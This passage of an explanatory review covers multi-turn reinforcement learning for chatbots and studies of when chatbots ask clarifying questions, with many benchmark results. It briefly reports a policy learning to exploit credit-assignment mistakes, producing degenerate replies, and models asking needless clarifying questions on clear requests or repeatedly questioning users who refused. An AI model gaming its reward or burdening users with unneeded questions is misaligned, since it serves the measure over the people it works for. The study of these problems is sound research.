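REFUEL's win rate rises from 54.6% at turn 1 to 59.4% at turn 5, while the win rate for REBEL with recorded histories and last-reply scoring falls from 60.0% to 48.4%. On average, using the model's own histories and playing conversations to the end each add nearly 3 points alone, and nearly 5 together. At turn 5, switching to the model's own histories adds 9 points by itself, as we would expect if covariate shift builds up over a conversation.

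All four REBEL and REFUEL variants generated new replies during training. The most conventional approach instead uses recorded replies as well as recorded histories. It did worse than no training, with average win rates against the untrained model of 45.8% using DPO and 46.7% using REBEL.

The 70-billion-parameter model's win rate falls from 70.4% to 55.4%, so its lead over the small untrained model narrows, but this doesn't necessarily mean its replies get worse. REFUEL is ahead of the larger model by only 3 or 4 points at turns 4 and 5. With 500 conversations, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance could explain the difference. The larger model is clearly better in the first two turns.

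Gao and colleagues also ran a test without a simulated user. They sent users' messages from existing conversations in the original order, whatever the chatbot replied. On Anthropic's dialogue data, REFUEL beat the untrained model 82.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% for REBEL with recorded histories and last-reply scoring. On UltraInteract, the set of reasoning tasks that also supplied the opening prompts for the main test, the figures were 79.6% and 70.4%. REBEL with recorded histories played to the end won only 34.4% of the time there, so playing conversations to the end can make results worse when the model has not trained on its own histories. Because the users' messages were fixed, the test measured how well a chatbot built on its own earlier replies, but not whether it could plan.

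### Comparing finished conversations

REFUEL needs a score for each conversation. Lang and colleagues' multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO) instead uses a preference model, which takes two finished conversations with the same opening and estimates the probability that a judge would prefer one to the other.

This matters when preferences do not fit on a single scale. Imagine three equal groups of students who rank tutoring styles as follows:

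- drill, discussion, lecture
- discussion, lecture, drill
- lecture, drill, discussion

Two-thirds of the students prefer drill to discussion, two-thirds prefer discussion to lecture, and two-thirds prefer lecture to drill. A model that compares two styles at a time can reproduce this cycle, but no set of scores can, because each style would have to score higher than the next.

No single style is best here, so MTPO aims for a Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory. In this setting it is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time:

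π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π preferred to π′)

The inner minimum finds the rival policy that does best against π, and the outer maximum finds the policy that does best against its own strongest rival. In the example, a tutor who uses each style a third of the time wins exactly half of all comparisons against any rival. As in ordinary RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. With this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

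MTPO approaches it through self-play. The current policy holds two conversations from the same opening, the preference model compares them, and training updates the policy:

π_new(y|s) ∝ π_ref(y|s)^(αη) · π_t(y|s)^(1−αη) · exp(η · Q(s, y))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α sets the strength of the penalty. Q is now the probability that a conversation containing reply y will be preferred to one generated by the current policy, minus the expected penalty. The other two factors keep the new policy close to the reference model and the current policy. MTPO compares the policy with its current version, so the standard rises as the policy improves, whereas the reward model in ordinary RLHF stays fixed while the policy changes.

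The competing conversation starts from the opening message, whereas in REFUEL both conversations branch from a shared point in the middle. A skilful recovery from a bad position may therefore receive little reward, because it is compared with conversations that may never have gone wrong.

Lang and colleagues prove that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the policy can set its probabilities separately for every possible conversation, which a language model can't do because changing its behaviour in one conversation also affects others. Their language-model version also leaves out the term that ties each policy to the previous one.

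### Teaching a student and selling a car

The main test of MTPO was a simulated lesson. A language model taught a topic such as the periodic table to a second model, which played a student with a preferred way of learning, for instance through discussion. The teacher was not given this preference in advance, so it had to infer it to teach well. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the example lessons and judged which of two lessons was better. Lang and colleagues then trained small T5 models to play the teacher.

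For the single-turn baseline, the judge compared two possible replies at one point in the lesson and was told to consider their effect on the whole conversation. Multi-turn RLHF used a reward model trained on comparisons of whole lessons. The MTPO figures are for a variant that mixes the current policy with the reference model during self-play, which makes the two lessons differ more.

| Share of comparisons won, with Gemini Ultra as judge | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
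|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO over multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |
| MTPO over single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |

The published table's entry for the reverse of the last comparison implies 93.1% at the larger size, a slight inconsistency, but the advantage is very large either way. Feedback on whole lessons accounts for part of it, but at the smaller size, moving from single-turn to multi-turn RLHF brought only a small gain. Most of MTPO's advantage there came with the switch from scores to preferences and self-play.

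Another baseline, much like REFUEL, continued the conversation from each reply to the end before the judge compared the two. It did no better than judging the replies directly, winning 48.5% of comparisons with a smaller model as judge. Lang and colleagues suggest that estimates of how a conversation will continue after a reply go out of date as the policy changes, which is consistent with REFUEL's argument for using fresh conversations.

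In their other test, a model played a car dealer trying to sell at the highest price. When training had direct access to the price, ordinary reinforcement learning earned an average reward of 58.4 and MTPO earned 57.1. When training relied on models trained on preference data, MTPO earned 58.6 and RLHF 53.2. Lang and colleagues had generated the preferences from prices using the Bradley–Terry formula, so the assumption behind RLHF held exactly, and MTPO still did better. Planning over a whole conversation helps whoever sets the goal, and the reward in this test served the seller, not the customer.

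Language models filled every role in these experiments and in the main test of REFUEL. GPT-4 judged REFUEL's conversations. Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences for training MTPO and then judged the lessons, so the 95.1% measures how well MTPO learned Gemini Ultra's preferences. Both teams tested their policies with the same kind of simulated user they had used in training. REFUEL's conversations had at most five turns and the lessons had about ten, far fewer than many real chats. Neither team compared its method with the other's.

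### The costs of computing and credit

Playing out conversations takes a lot of compute. REFUEL must generate two endings for every comparison, running both the policy and a much larger user model. In addition to the policy and the simulated user, MTPO needs a preference model and a critic, a model that predicts how well a conversation will turn out. With models of at most 3 billion parameters and 16 of Google's AI chips, Lang and colleagues typically managed one training step every ten seconds. REFUEL needs no critic. Gao and colleagues left PPO out of their comparison because the extra network would have taken too much memory, so it is unclear whether REFUEL gives up any quality to save compute and memory.

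A cheaper option is to collect scored conversations once and train on them as in supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, do this with a method called Refit, which maximises

E[R · Σ ln π(y|s)]

The sum is over all the model's replies in a conversation, and R is the conversation's score. Each reply gets credit in proportion to R, so in a conversation that ends well, a pointless question gets as much credit as an excellent answer.

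The goal is to maximize the average score of the new policy's conversations. Weighting each logged conversation's score by u, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, gives an estimate of that average. Refit replaces u with 1 + ln u, which is never larger, so the result is a lower bound on the average. The two weights are equal when u is 1, but when the new policy makes a conversation ten times as likely, u is 10 and 1 + ln u is only 3.3. The approximation is therefore good near the starting model and gets worse as training moves away from it.

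If all scores lie between 9 and 10, Refit imitates the worst conversation almost as strongly as the best. A variant called Swift compares each conversation with others that began with the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the spread, so training discourages the replies in below-average conversations.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on six datasets of questions in conversations of three steps, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In most of these tests the simulated teacher simply encouraged the model to think again before answering. Swift had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 such experiments. In two others, the model could also ask clarifying questions:

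| Accuracy | Untrained | Best earlier method | Refit | Swift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10% | 20% | 28% | 24% |
| SciQA | 6% | 14% | 24% | 26% |

These figures have standard errors of about 6 points. GPT-4o's overall rating was the reward in training. Even so, GPT-4o still rated the untrained model's conversations highest on average on both datasets. Accuracy also stayed far below its level in the experiments without clarifying questions. There was no human evaluation.

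Assigning credit gets harder when training continues with new conversations, because the policy can learn to exploit mistakes in how credit is assigned. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, had one model play all the participants in negotiations and in Werewolf, a party game about hidden identities, and gave a reward only at the end. Poor replies earned credit whenever the conversation ended well. In Werewolf one team always wins, so some players received a reward even when everyone had played badly. Replies that repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages were common.

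The team's algorithm passes credit back from the end of the conversation, first from turn to turn and then from token to token within each turn. Training began with supervised fine-tuning on good conversations. Although the reward was for the whole conversation, the team also had GPT-5 check every reply, cancelled the turn-level credit of replies that failed, and stopped training when too many did. According to Jiang and colleagues, training easily failed without these measures.

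The method worked with the safeguards. In 100 negotiations with the untrained model, the trained model showed more skill at compromise and persuasion than one trained on rewards for single utterances. In the game Werewolf, training raised the werewolf team's win rate from about 55% to 72%. The Werewolf result is more independent because the rules of the game determine who wins, whereas GPT-5 both supplied the rewards for the negotiations and judged them.

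### Plentiful feedback and scarce feedback

A deployed chatbot may get feedback on nearly every reply but only occasionally on a whole conversation. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) use the feedback on single replies to train a lower-level policy that writes the replies, with a setting that fixes the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. They use the feedback on whole conversations to train a small upper-level policy that chooses this setting for each type of user.

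The advantage is that the scarce feedback has to determine far fewer parameters. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, the plentiful feedback determines 49, leaving one to adjust at the upper level. This cuts the number of whole-conversation verdicts required by about 98%.

Rastogi and colleagues tested the method on simulated five-turn chats that began with questions from Anthropic's data. One language model played users such as a child or an expert and rated each reply. Another judged whether the user would be satisfied with the whole conversation. Optimising each reply separately could reduce overall satisfaction, because some replies seemed acceptable on their own but did harm over the five turns. Choosing the balance for each type of user gave the highest overall satisfaction.

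This is direct evidence, although from simulation, that improving individual replies can make the whole conversation worse. The method addresses only part of the problem because it picks one setting for the conversation in advance. It can learn that children need more cautious answers, but not that it should respond to a particular request with a question first and answer later.

### Simulated users and real people

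Most of these methods depend on a language model behaving enough like a human user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resulting gains carry over to people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same algorithm, judges and scoring rules, and changed only the simulated user.

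One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter chatbot instructed to play a user, which is the most common approach. Another was the same chatbot fine-tuned on what people had written in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Role-playing chatbots tend to be cooperative and to write clear, well-organised messages, whereas real users leave things out, rephrase their requests and get annoyed.

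In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each chatted with two of the assistants at once for at least five turns. Suh and colleagues took this format from CollabLLM, an earlier project that trained chatbots with simulated users. They also used WildBench, a benchmark of real conversations in which the assistant writes only the last reply, and had language models score simulated chats out of 100.

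| Training of the assistant | Win rate over untrained, human study | Win rate over untrained, WildBench | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| With role-playing user | 50.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| With fine-tuned user | 58.1% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |
| Single replies to recorded real histories | not tested | 67.9% | 87.8 | 80.9 |

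Training with the role-playing user produced no detectable benefit for people. Yet the same assistant gained 20 points in chats with the simulator it had trained with, nearly matching the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. A test that used the same simulator as training would not have shown the difference. The main results for REFUEL and MTPO come from this kind of test. They show that the algorithms can optimise a conversation with a given partner, but they are weak evidence of a benefit to people.

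Making the role-playing user more realistic helped somewhat. Starting each chat with a real user's message raised the win rate on WildBench to 59.9%, and adding personality descriptions, such as that of an impatient user, raised it to 61.3%. Using a model with 32 billion parameters to play the user brought no significant further gain, but fine-tuning a model of that size on real users' messages raised the assistant's win rate to 75.0%. A more capable chatbot can learn more from examples of real users, but without that training it is not necessarily a more realistic user.

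Training on single replies to recorded histories did badly in the REFUEL experiments, but the last row of the table shows a better result. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant this way on real WildChat conversations. On WildBench it beat every assistant trained with a role-playing user and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned user. WildBench favours this approach because it also tests one reply to a fixed history. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored higher with every simulator, but only by 1 to 2 points out of 100.

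The two sets of results are compatible, because either the replies or the user in a training conversation can be unrealistic. Recorded chats have real users but another model's replies, while chats with a role-playing chatbot have the model's own replies but an artificial user. Gao and colleagues, testing with an artificial user, showed that training on another model's replies hurts performance. Suh and colleagues showed the same for training with an unrealistic user, in tests that included people. For open-ended chat, a developer without a realistic simulator may do better to train on single replies to real conversations than on whole conversations with a role-playing chatbot.

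The human study was limited to writing tasks and small assistants, and it did not include the assistant trained on recorded histories. The two assistants also shared one history, as in Anthropic's early comparisons. Still, the advantage of training with the fine-tuned user tended to grow over the turns, which is consistent with better handling of long chats.

Fine-tuning a simulator also doesn't permanently remove covariate shift. The simulator learns how people responded to the assistants of its time, so a new assistant that asks many more questions will create situations for which the simulator has few real examples. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few more turns, or retraining the simulator as the assistant changes.

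## Teaching a chatbot when to ask a clarifying question

A clarifying question does not answer the user's request, so it is useful only if it improves the rest of the conversation. Whether a chatbot should ask one depends on how likely its best guess is to be right, how easily the user can correct a wrong guess, and how much trouble the question causes.

### When asking pays

Suppose that a right answer given at once is worth 1, and that the chatbot's best guess at what the user means is right with probability p. If the guess is wrong, the user objects, the chatbot tries again, and the conversation ends up being worth r. Asking first costs c in time and annoyance but then leads to the right answer. On average, answering at once is worth p + (1 − p)r and asking is worth 1 − c. Asking is therefore better when

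(1 − p)(1 − r) > c

The left-hand side is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the value that a wrong guess loses.

Suppose a user asks for a weekend itinerary for Cambridge, and the chatbot estimates a 60% chance that they mean the English city. If a right first answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0.5, and asking first subtracts 0.1, then answering for the English city is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and asking is worth 0.9, so the chatbot should ask. If the user has already mentioned British trains, the chance might be 90%. Answering is then worth 0.95, so the chatbot should answer without asking. The two options are equal when the chance is 80%.

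Stakes matter as much as ambiguity. With this penalty for asking, asking is never better than guessing when a wrong guess is easy to fix (r at 0.9), but it is better, even when the chatbot is nearly sure, if a wrong guess does lasting harm. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". With r at −5 and p at 0.95, acting at once is worth only 0.7.

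The formula assumes that asking always leads to the right answer. If the chatbot is right with probability q after hearing the user's reply, the condition becomes

(q − p)(1 − r) > c

In the first Cambridge case, asking is worthwhile only if q is above 0.8. If the question is vague or the chatbot can't use the reply, asking is pointless no matter how ambiguous the request is.

### Why raters may prefer the guess

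Raters usually judge the next reply without seeing how the conversation continues. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this leads raters to prefer complete but presumptuous answers. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, simulated users who wanted film recommendations and scored each reply by how many of the user's constraints the films met. A clarifying question scored nothing at the first step because it recommended no films, but by the second step, asking had produced better recommendations than answering at once, especially when the request was very vague.

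Even raters who could perfectly predict how a conversation would end would not fully solve the problem, because a preference pair records which reply is better but not by how much. Suppose the Cambridge raters wrote the request themselves and could make such predictions when comparing an answer based on a guess at the request's meaning with a clarifying question. In 60% of cases the guess is right, and they value the answer at 1 and the question at 0.9. In the other 40% the guess is wrong, and they value the answer at 0.5 and the question at 0.9. The raters would prefer guessing in most comparisons, even though asking is worth more on average (0.9 versus 0.8).

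A reward model fitted to these choices scores the guess about 0.41 higher. If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the ideal policy under the standard RLHF objective produces the guess about 58 times as often as the other reply. Recording how strongly raters prefer a reply, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat, would preserve some of the information that a simple choice leaves out.

### How rarely chatbots ask

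OpenAI acknowledged the problem when it launched ChatGPT. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, cite its announcement for the point that such systems usually guess what the user intended. They then measured how often models do the things people do to establish a shared understanding, and counted three kinds of message:

- clarifying questions, which check what the other person meant
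- follow-up questions, which ask for more about something already understood
- acknowledgements, such as "I see"

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 human conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write its own message. GPT-4 then classified the messages, and GPT-3.5's were 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain one of these acts.

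That figure is rough. It is the mean of three reported reductions, which were 64.3% for follow-up questions, 83.4% for acknowledgements and 84.8% for clarifying questions, and the figure for clarifying questions covers only the lessons. Average reductions calculated from the rates published for each collection are smaller, at about 48% for follow-up questions and 76% for acknowledgements. GPT-3.5 was below the human rate in all nine comparisons, but the gap was negligible for follow-up questions in lessons.

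People also rarely asked clarifying questions. These made up 3.8% of teachers' messages, 3.1% of supporters' and 0.3% of persuaders'. GPT-3.5 asked them in 0.6% of its messages as a teacher and never as a supporter or persuader.

Herlihy and colleagues studied more typical chatbot requests, using a language model to classify 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats. The model marked more than 23% as missing something important for a good answer, such as one asking why a friend barely talked to the user any more. That figure is an estimate, because the researchers had not yet checked the classifier against human judgement. GPT-4 usually answered even these requests directly. It sometimes gave a long reply with different answers for different cases, and it seldom asked a short clarifying question.

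### Is preference training to blame?

Shaikh and colleagues trace part of the gap to preference data. In UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from an AI model instead of people, 13.77% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected replies. Training on these pairs could teach a model to avoid asking questions. But the count included every question, even polite offers of more help, so it does not show whether replies with clarifying questions were rejected more often.

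They also compared models before and after preference training. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with DPO and tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human preferences. The table shows how often each model used the three acts when it played the supporter.

| Share of supporter's messages | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
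| Humans | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral, SFT only | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral, SFT and DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama, SFT only | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama, SFT and PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.6% |

Follow-up questions fell in all three comparisons, by about 26% for Llama with DPO and about 20% in the other two. Acknowledgements fell for Llama but rose enough for Mistral to raise its total for the three acts from 32.6% to 36.0%. Preference training therefore does not always reduce such acts.

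The models asked too few clarifying questions to support a conclusion. Each model wrote about 1,100 messages, and Llama's SFT and DPO versions differed by only one or two questions. Mistral asked hardly any after SFT, before preference training began. This may be partly due to its SFT data, since only about 12% of the examples had a question anywhere in the assistant's messages.

Timing got worse more consistently. As DPO went on, Mistral's timing of each of the three acts matched that of human supporters less and less. In the Llama models, agreement with human timing also fell by around 40% on average after either DPO or PPO.

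These results make it likely that standard preference training discourages follow-up questions and harms timing. It plausibly suppresses clarifying questions in particular, but this is unproven. Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that raters who see only single turns underestimate the value of asking, and that raters like long answers covering every possibility more than the users who have to read them do.

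Changing a chatbot's instructions helps only partly. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge, its follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, well above the human rate, but its timing hardly improved. Herlihy and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask about important details only if they were missing. This improved its film recommendations for vague requests, but the model tended to ask more than three questions at once when a request was very vague. Telling it to consider whether it had enough information before replying changed little.

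### Rating a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang and colleagues change how preference pairs get their labels. They worked with short factual questions for which human annotators had found several acceptable answers, often because people understood the question differently. Each answer stands for a user who wanted it. Their method has five steps:

1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
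2. A second model, playing each user in turn, replies to each clarifying question.
3. The first model answers each of these users.
4. A program scores each clarifying question by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, and scores the direct answer in the same way. The direct answer wins ties.
5. DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

If 60% of users who ask about "football" mean the American game, a direct answer about that game scores 0.6. A question that lets the model satisfy everyone scores 1. The program averages over users before it compares replies, so a reply that suits a narrow majority doesn't come out ahead if it is much worse for everyone else. In the earlier formula, a wrong guess scores 0 and asking a question barely lowers the score, so asking is better whenever q is greater than p.

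To test the labels, Zhang and colleagues trained models that always ask a clarifying question. They trained one version using the new labels and another using an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million judgements of single replies. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missing and wrong answers.

| Answer quality (F1) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
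| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with single-reply scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with simulated later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO with simulated later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Labels based on simulated later turns beat single-reply scores by 4 to 6 points with every base model tested. This is good evidence that a judge needs to see what a clarifying question leads to in order to tell whether the question is useful.

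The gain over answering directly is harder to interpret. Asking helped even when the original question had only one meaning, raising Llama 2's score on such questions from 25.4 to 38.3. In the tests, GPT-4 played the user and was given the correct answer, which real people asking a factual question usually don't know. The program discarded any reply that contained the answer, but a reply could still include a strong hint.

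The models also learned what to ask much better than when to ask. When Llama 2 could choose whether to ask, it answered directly 44% of the time. Zhang and colleagues counted a direct answer as the right choice when the question was clear and the answer would be correct. By that measure, Llama 2 chose correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choices with the same share of direct answers. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. A separate model trained to predict when to ask matched the labels better, at 59.0%, but led to slightly worse answers. Matching the labels doesn't guarantee better answers, because clarifying an ambiguous question helps only if the model can use the reply.

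### Practising both choices

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), a method that trains a chatbot to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering. It starts from conversations in which the right choice at each turn is already known. The recorded reply becomes the preferred reply in a pair, and Google's Gemini Ultra writes the rejected one, which makes the opposite choice.

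During training, the model also writes its own reply. If it makes the wrong move, its reply becomes the rejected half of the pair. If it makes the right move, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer, which the program compares with the correct one. If the result is good, the model's own conversation becomes the preferred half of the pair; otherwise, it becomes the rejected half. Each update uses the ordinary DPO formula.

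In one test on company accounts, a user asked for a firm's total liabilities without naming a year. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave the figure for 2019. The model trained with Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT) asked which year the user meant, was told 2018, and gave the right figure.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, training every version on 50 conversations. The first score in the table rates the model's choice between asking and answering, giving both equal weight. The second rates the answers the model gave after asking a question.

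| Training | Choosing to ask or answer (F1) | Answering after a question (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT with prepared replies only | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT with the model's own replies, not played to the end | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Much of the improvement in choosing when to ask a clarifying question comes from training on the model's own replies, as one would expect from the argument about covariate shift. Playing conversations out to the end helps the model only a little with that choice, but it makes the answers that follow much better.

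ACT's advantage over SFT is largest when data are scarce. With 250 training conversations, ACT scored 89.6 on choosing when to ask, and SFT scored 86.9. Results were less consistent on a story comprehension task, where SFT chose slightly better than ACT after 100 conversations. On database queries, knowing when to ask was no longer the main difficulty after 100 conversations. Both methods chose correctly at least 97% of the time, but the final query gave the right result less than half the time.

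The experiment also shows that standard preference training does not permanently stop a model from asking clarifying questions. Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr, a model trained with SFT and then DPO on UltraFeedback, the recipe that Shaikh and colleagues copied in their Mistral experiment. Fifty conversations were enough to teach Zephyr a better policy. With the same 50 conversations, it did better than the original Mistral model, which had no earlier chat training.

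ACT depends on conversations in which each turn has a single right action. Chen and colleagues consider this their biggest limitation, because crowdsourced labels are noisy and can teach a model to ask unnecessary questions.

### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, don't label questions or answers as right. They reward any reply that leads to a good conversation, so the model can also learn to make suggestions or to check a draft with the user. The reward for a reply m, given the history h and the user's goal g, is

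reward(m) = E[R(h, m, f | g)]

Here f is a possible continuation of the conversation, and E averages over several continuations with a simulated user. The score for a whole conversation is

R = S − min(λ · tokens, 1) + J

S measures how closely the final result matches a reference, such as the correct solution to a mathematics problem. The middle term is a penalty for the text that the user has to read and write, with λ setting the rate and 1 as the maximum. A good question can raise S by improving the final result, but it also adds to the penalty because the user has to read and answer it. J is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1. It can reward a question for making the chat feel interactive, even if the user's reply adds nothing useful.

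An example from the CollabLLM paper shows how short-term and long-term scores can conflict. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one immediately and added steps the user had not requested, such as removing common words. CollabLLM first asked about the user's preferences. A language model that judged only the next reply for helpfulness scored the untrained model's code higher. The multi-turn reward was much higher for the question when it was calculated over the next two or three turns.

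Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on three simulated tasks: editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. In mathematics, the original model was right 11.0% of the time, while the best version of the trained model, CollabLLM, was right 16.5% of the time and wrote about 30% less text. Instructing the original model to ask questions raised its accuracy to 12.5%. On the document task, scoring replies by looking ahead to later turns worked better than applying the same scoring to the next reply alone.

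The CollabLLM paper reports a study in which 201 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns. Participants used the untrained model, the same model with instructions to be proactive, or CollabLLM. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Ratings of the untrained model fell in the later turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. People took longer with the instructed model than with either of the others, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same questions.

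This is the best evidence that the approach can help real users, but it does not isolate the effect of clarifying questions, because participants also valued CollabLLM's suggestions. It also conflicts with the later experiment by Suh and colleagues. Like CollabLLM, their smaller assistant was trained with a chatbot playing the user, but they found no detectable benefit to people from this training. Some CollabLLM users said it asked for information they had already given.

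### The cost of asking too much

Wu and colleagues tested whether the habit of asking carried over to other tasks. They gave the code-trained version of CollabLLM questions about short passages, some ambiguous and others clear.

| | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.44% | 95.60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 16.26% | 90.40% |
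| CollabLLM | 52.84% | 72.32% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification on more than three times as many ambiguous questions as the untrained model did. But the share of clear questions it answered directly was 18 points lower, and it asked for needless clarification on more than a quarter of them. Averaged across both types of question, CollabLLM scored 62.6% and the untrained model 53.3%. This average treats the two types as equally common, which they may not be in practice.

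If every mistake counts the same, CollabLLM does better than the untrained model only when at least a third of questions are ambiguous. Herlihy and colleagues estimated that 23% of chatbot requests are ambiguous. At that rate, CollabLLM would choose correctly whether to ask a clarifying question 68% of the time, compared with 73% for the untrained model.

Some mistakes are worse than others, however. In the Cambridge example, failing to ask when p is 0.6 loses 0.1, while asking needlessly when p is 0.9 loses 0.05. With those losses, CollabLLM does better once about a fifth of questions are ambiguous. Whether its training helped therefore depends on what users ask and how much they mind clarifying questions.

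### Chatbots and agents in 2025 and 2026

Newer models ask more clarifying questions, but not reliably at the right time. The most detailed test is *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which contains 6,120 short dialogues built from 1,020 ambiguous requests. Each request is paired with six kinds of simulated user, including some who give vague or contradictory replies and some who refuse to clarify. At each turn, the model must choose between asking and answering. The table gives the share of correct choices for four of the ten models tested.

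| Situation | Right choice | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous opening request | Ask | 77.7% | 89.4% | 75.1% | 87.4% |
| User's reply was vague | Ask | 81.9% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 36.5% |
| User's reply was contradictory | Ask | 82.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% | 42.4% |
| User's reply was precise | Answer | 69.2% | 48.7% | 36.8% | 96.6% |
| User refused to clarify | Answer | 40.7% | 14.5% | 35.6% | 72.9% |

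Luo and colleagues conclude that models answer too early, and that this gets worse as a dialogue gets longer. This describes Qwen well, but after the first exchange Gemini and Claude mostly made the opposite mistake. They often asked another question when the user had just given a precise reply, and Gemini kept questioning 85% of the users who had refused. Asking again is correct for four of the six kinds of user, so a program that always asked would average about 67% at this stage. The ten models averaged between 58% and 77%.

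The reported decline over turns also looks steeper than it is. GPT-4.1's accuracy falls from 77.7% at the first turn to 56.9% at the second. For all ten models, second-turn accuracy is within one percentage point of first-turn accuracy multiplied by the model's average accuracy across the kinds of user. The scoring therefore seems to count a second choice as correct only if the first was also correct, which makes accuracy fall even when a model chooses equally well each time.

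Models ask clarifying questions much less often when nothing prompts them to consider whether to ask. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when the task was to answer the questions, even the model that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Models asked even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

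The models do recognise ambiguity more often than they act on it, but the gap is probably smaller than it looks from these numbers. Many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent skill was a tendency to say yes. They were also instructed to answer, which discouraged them from asking clarifying questions.

Clarifying questions matter more for agents, models that carry out tasks with software, because they may do a lot of work on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on 300 sessions of workplace tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's questions were more specific than Claude's, yet it completed only 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with 11% for Claude. A model that asks more often is therefore not necessarily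 more successful, though the models differ in too many other ways to show that asking did any harm.

Newer training methods therefore reward good judgement and useful questions, not just the number of questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to clarify either questioned every request or asked vague questions. Their method, CIGAsk, scores a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model gives to the correct answer:

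gain = ln P(answer | with the reply) − ln P(answer | without it)

A reply that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 earns a reward of ln 3 ≈ 1.1, and a reply that leaves it unchanged earns zero. A separate reward, which depends on whether the request was ambiguous, teaches the model when to ask.

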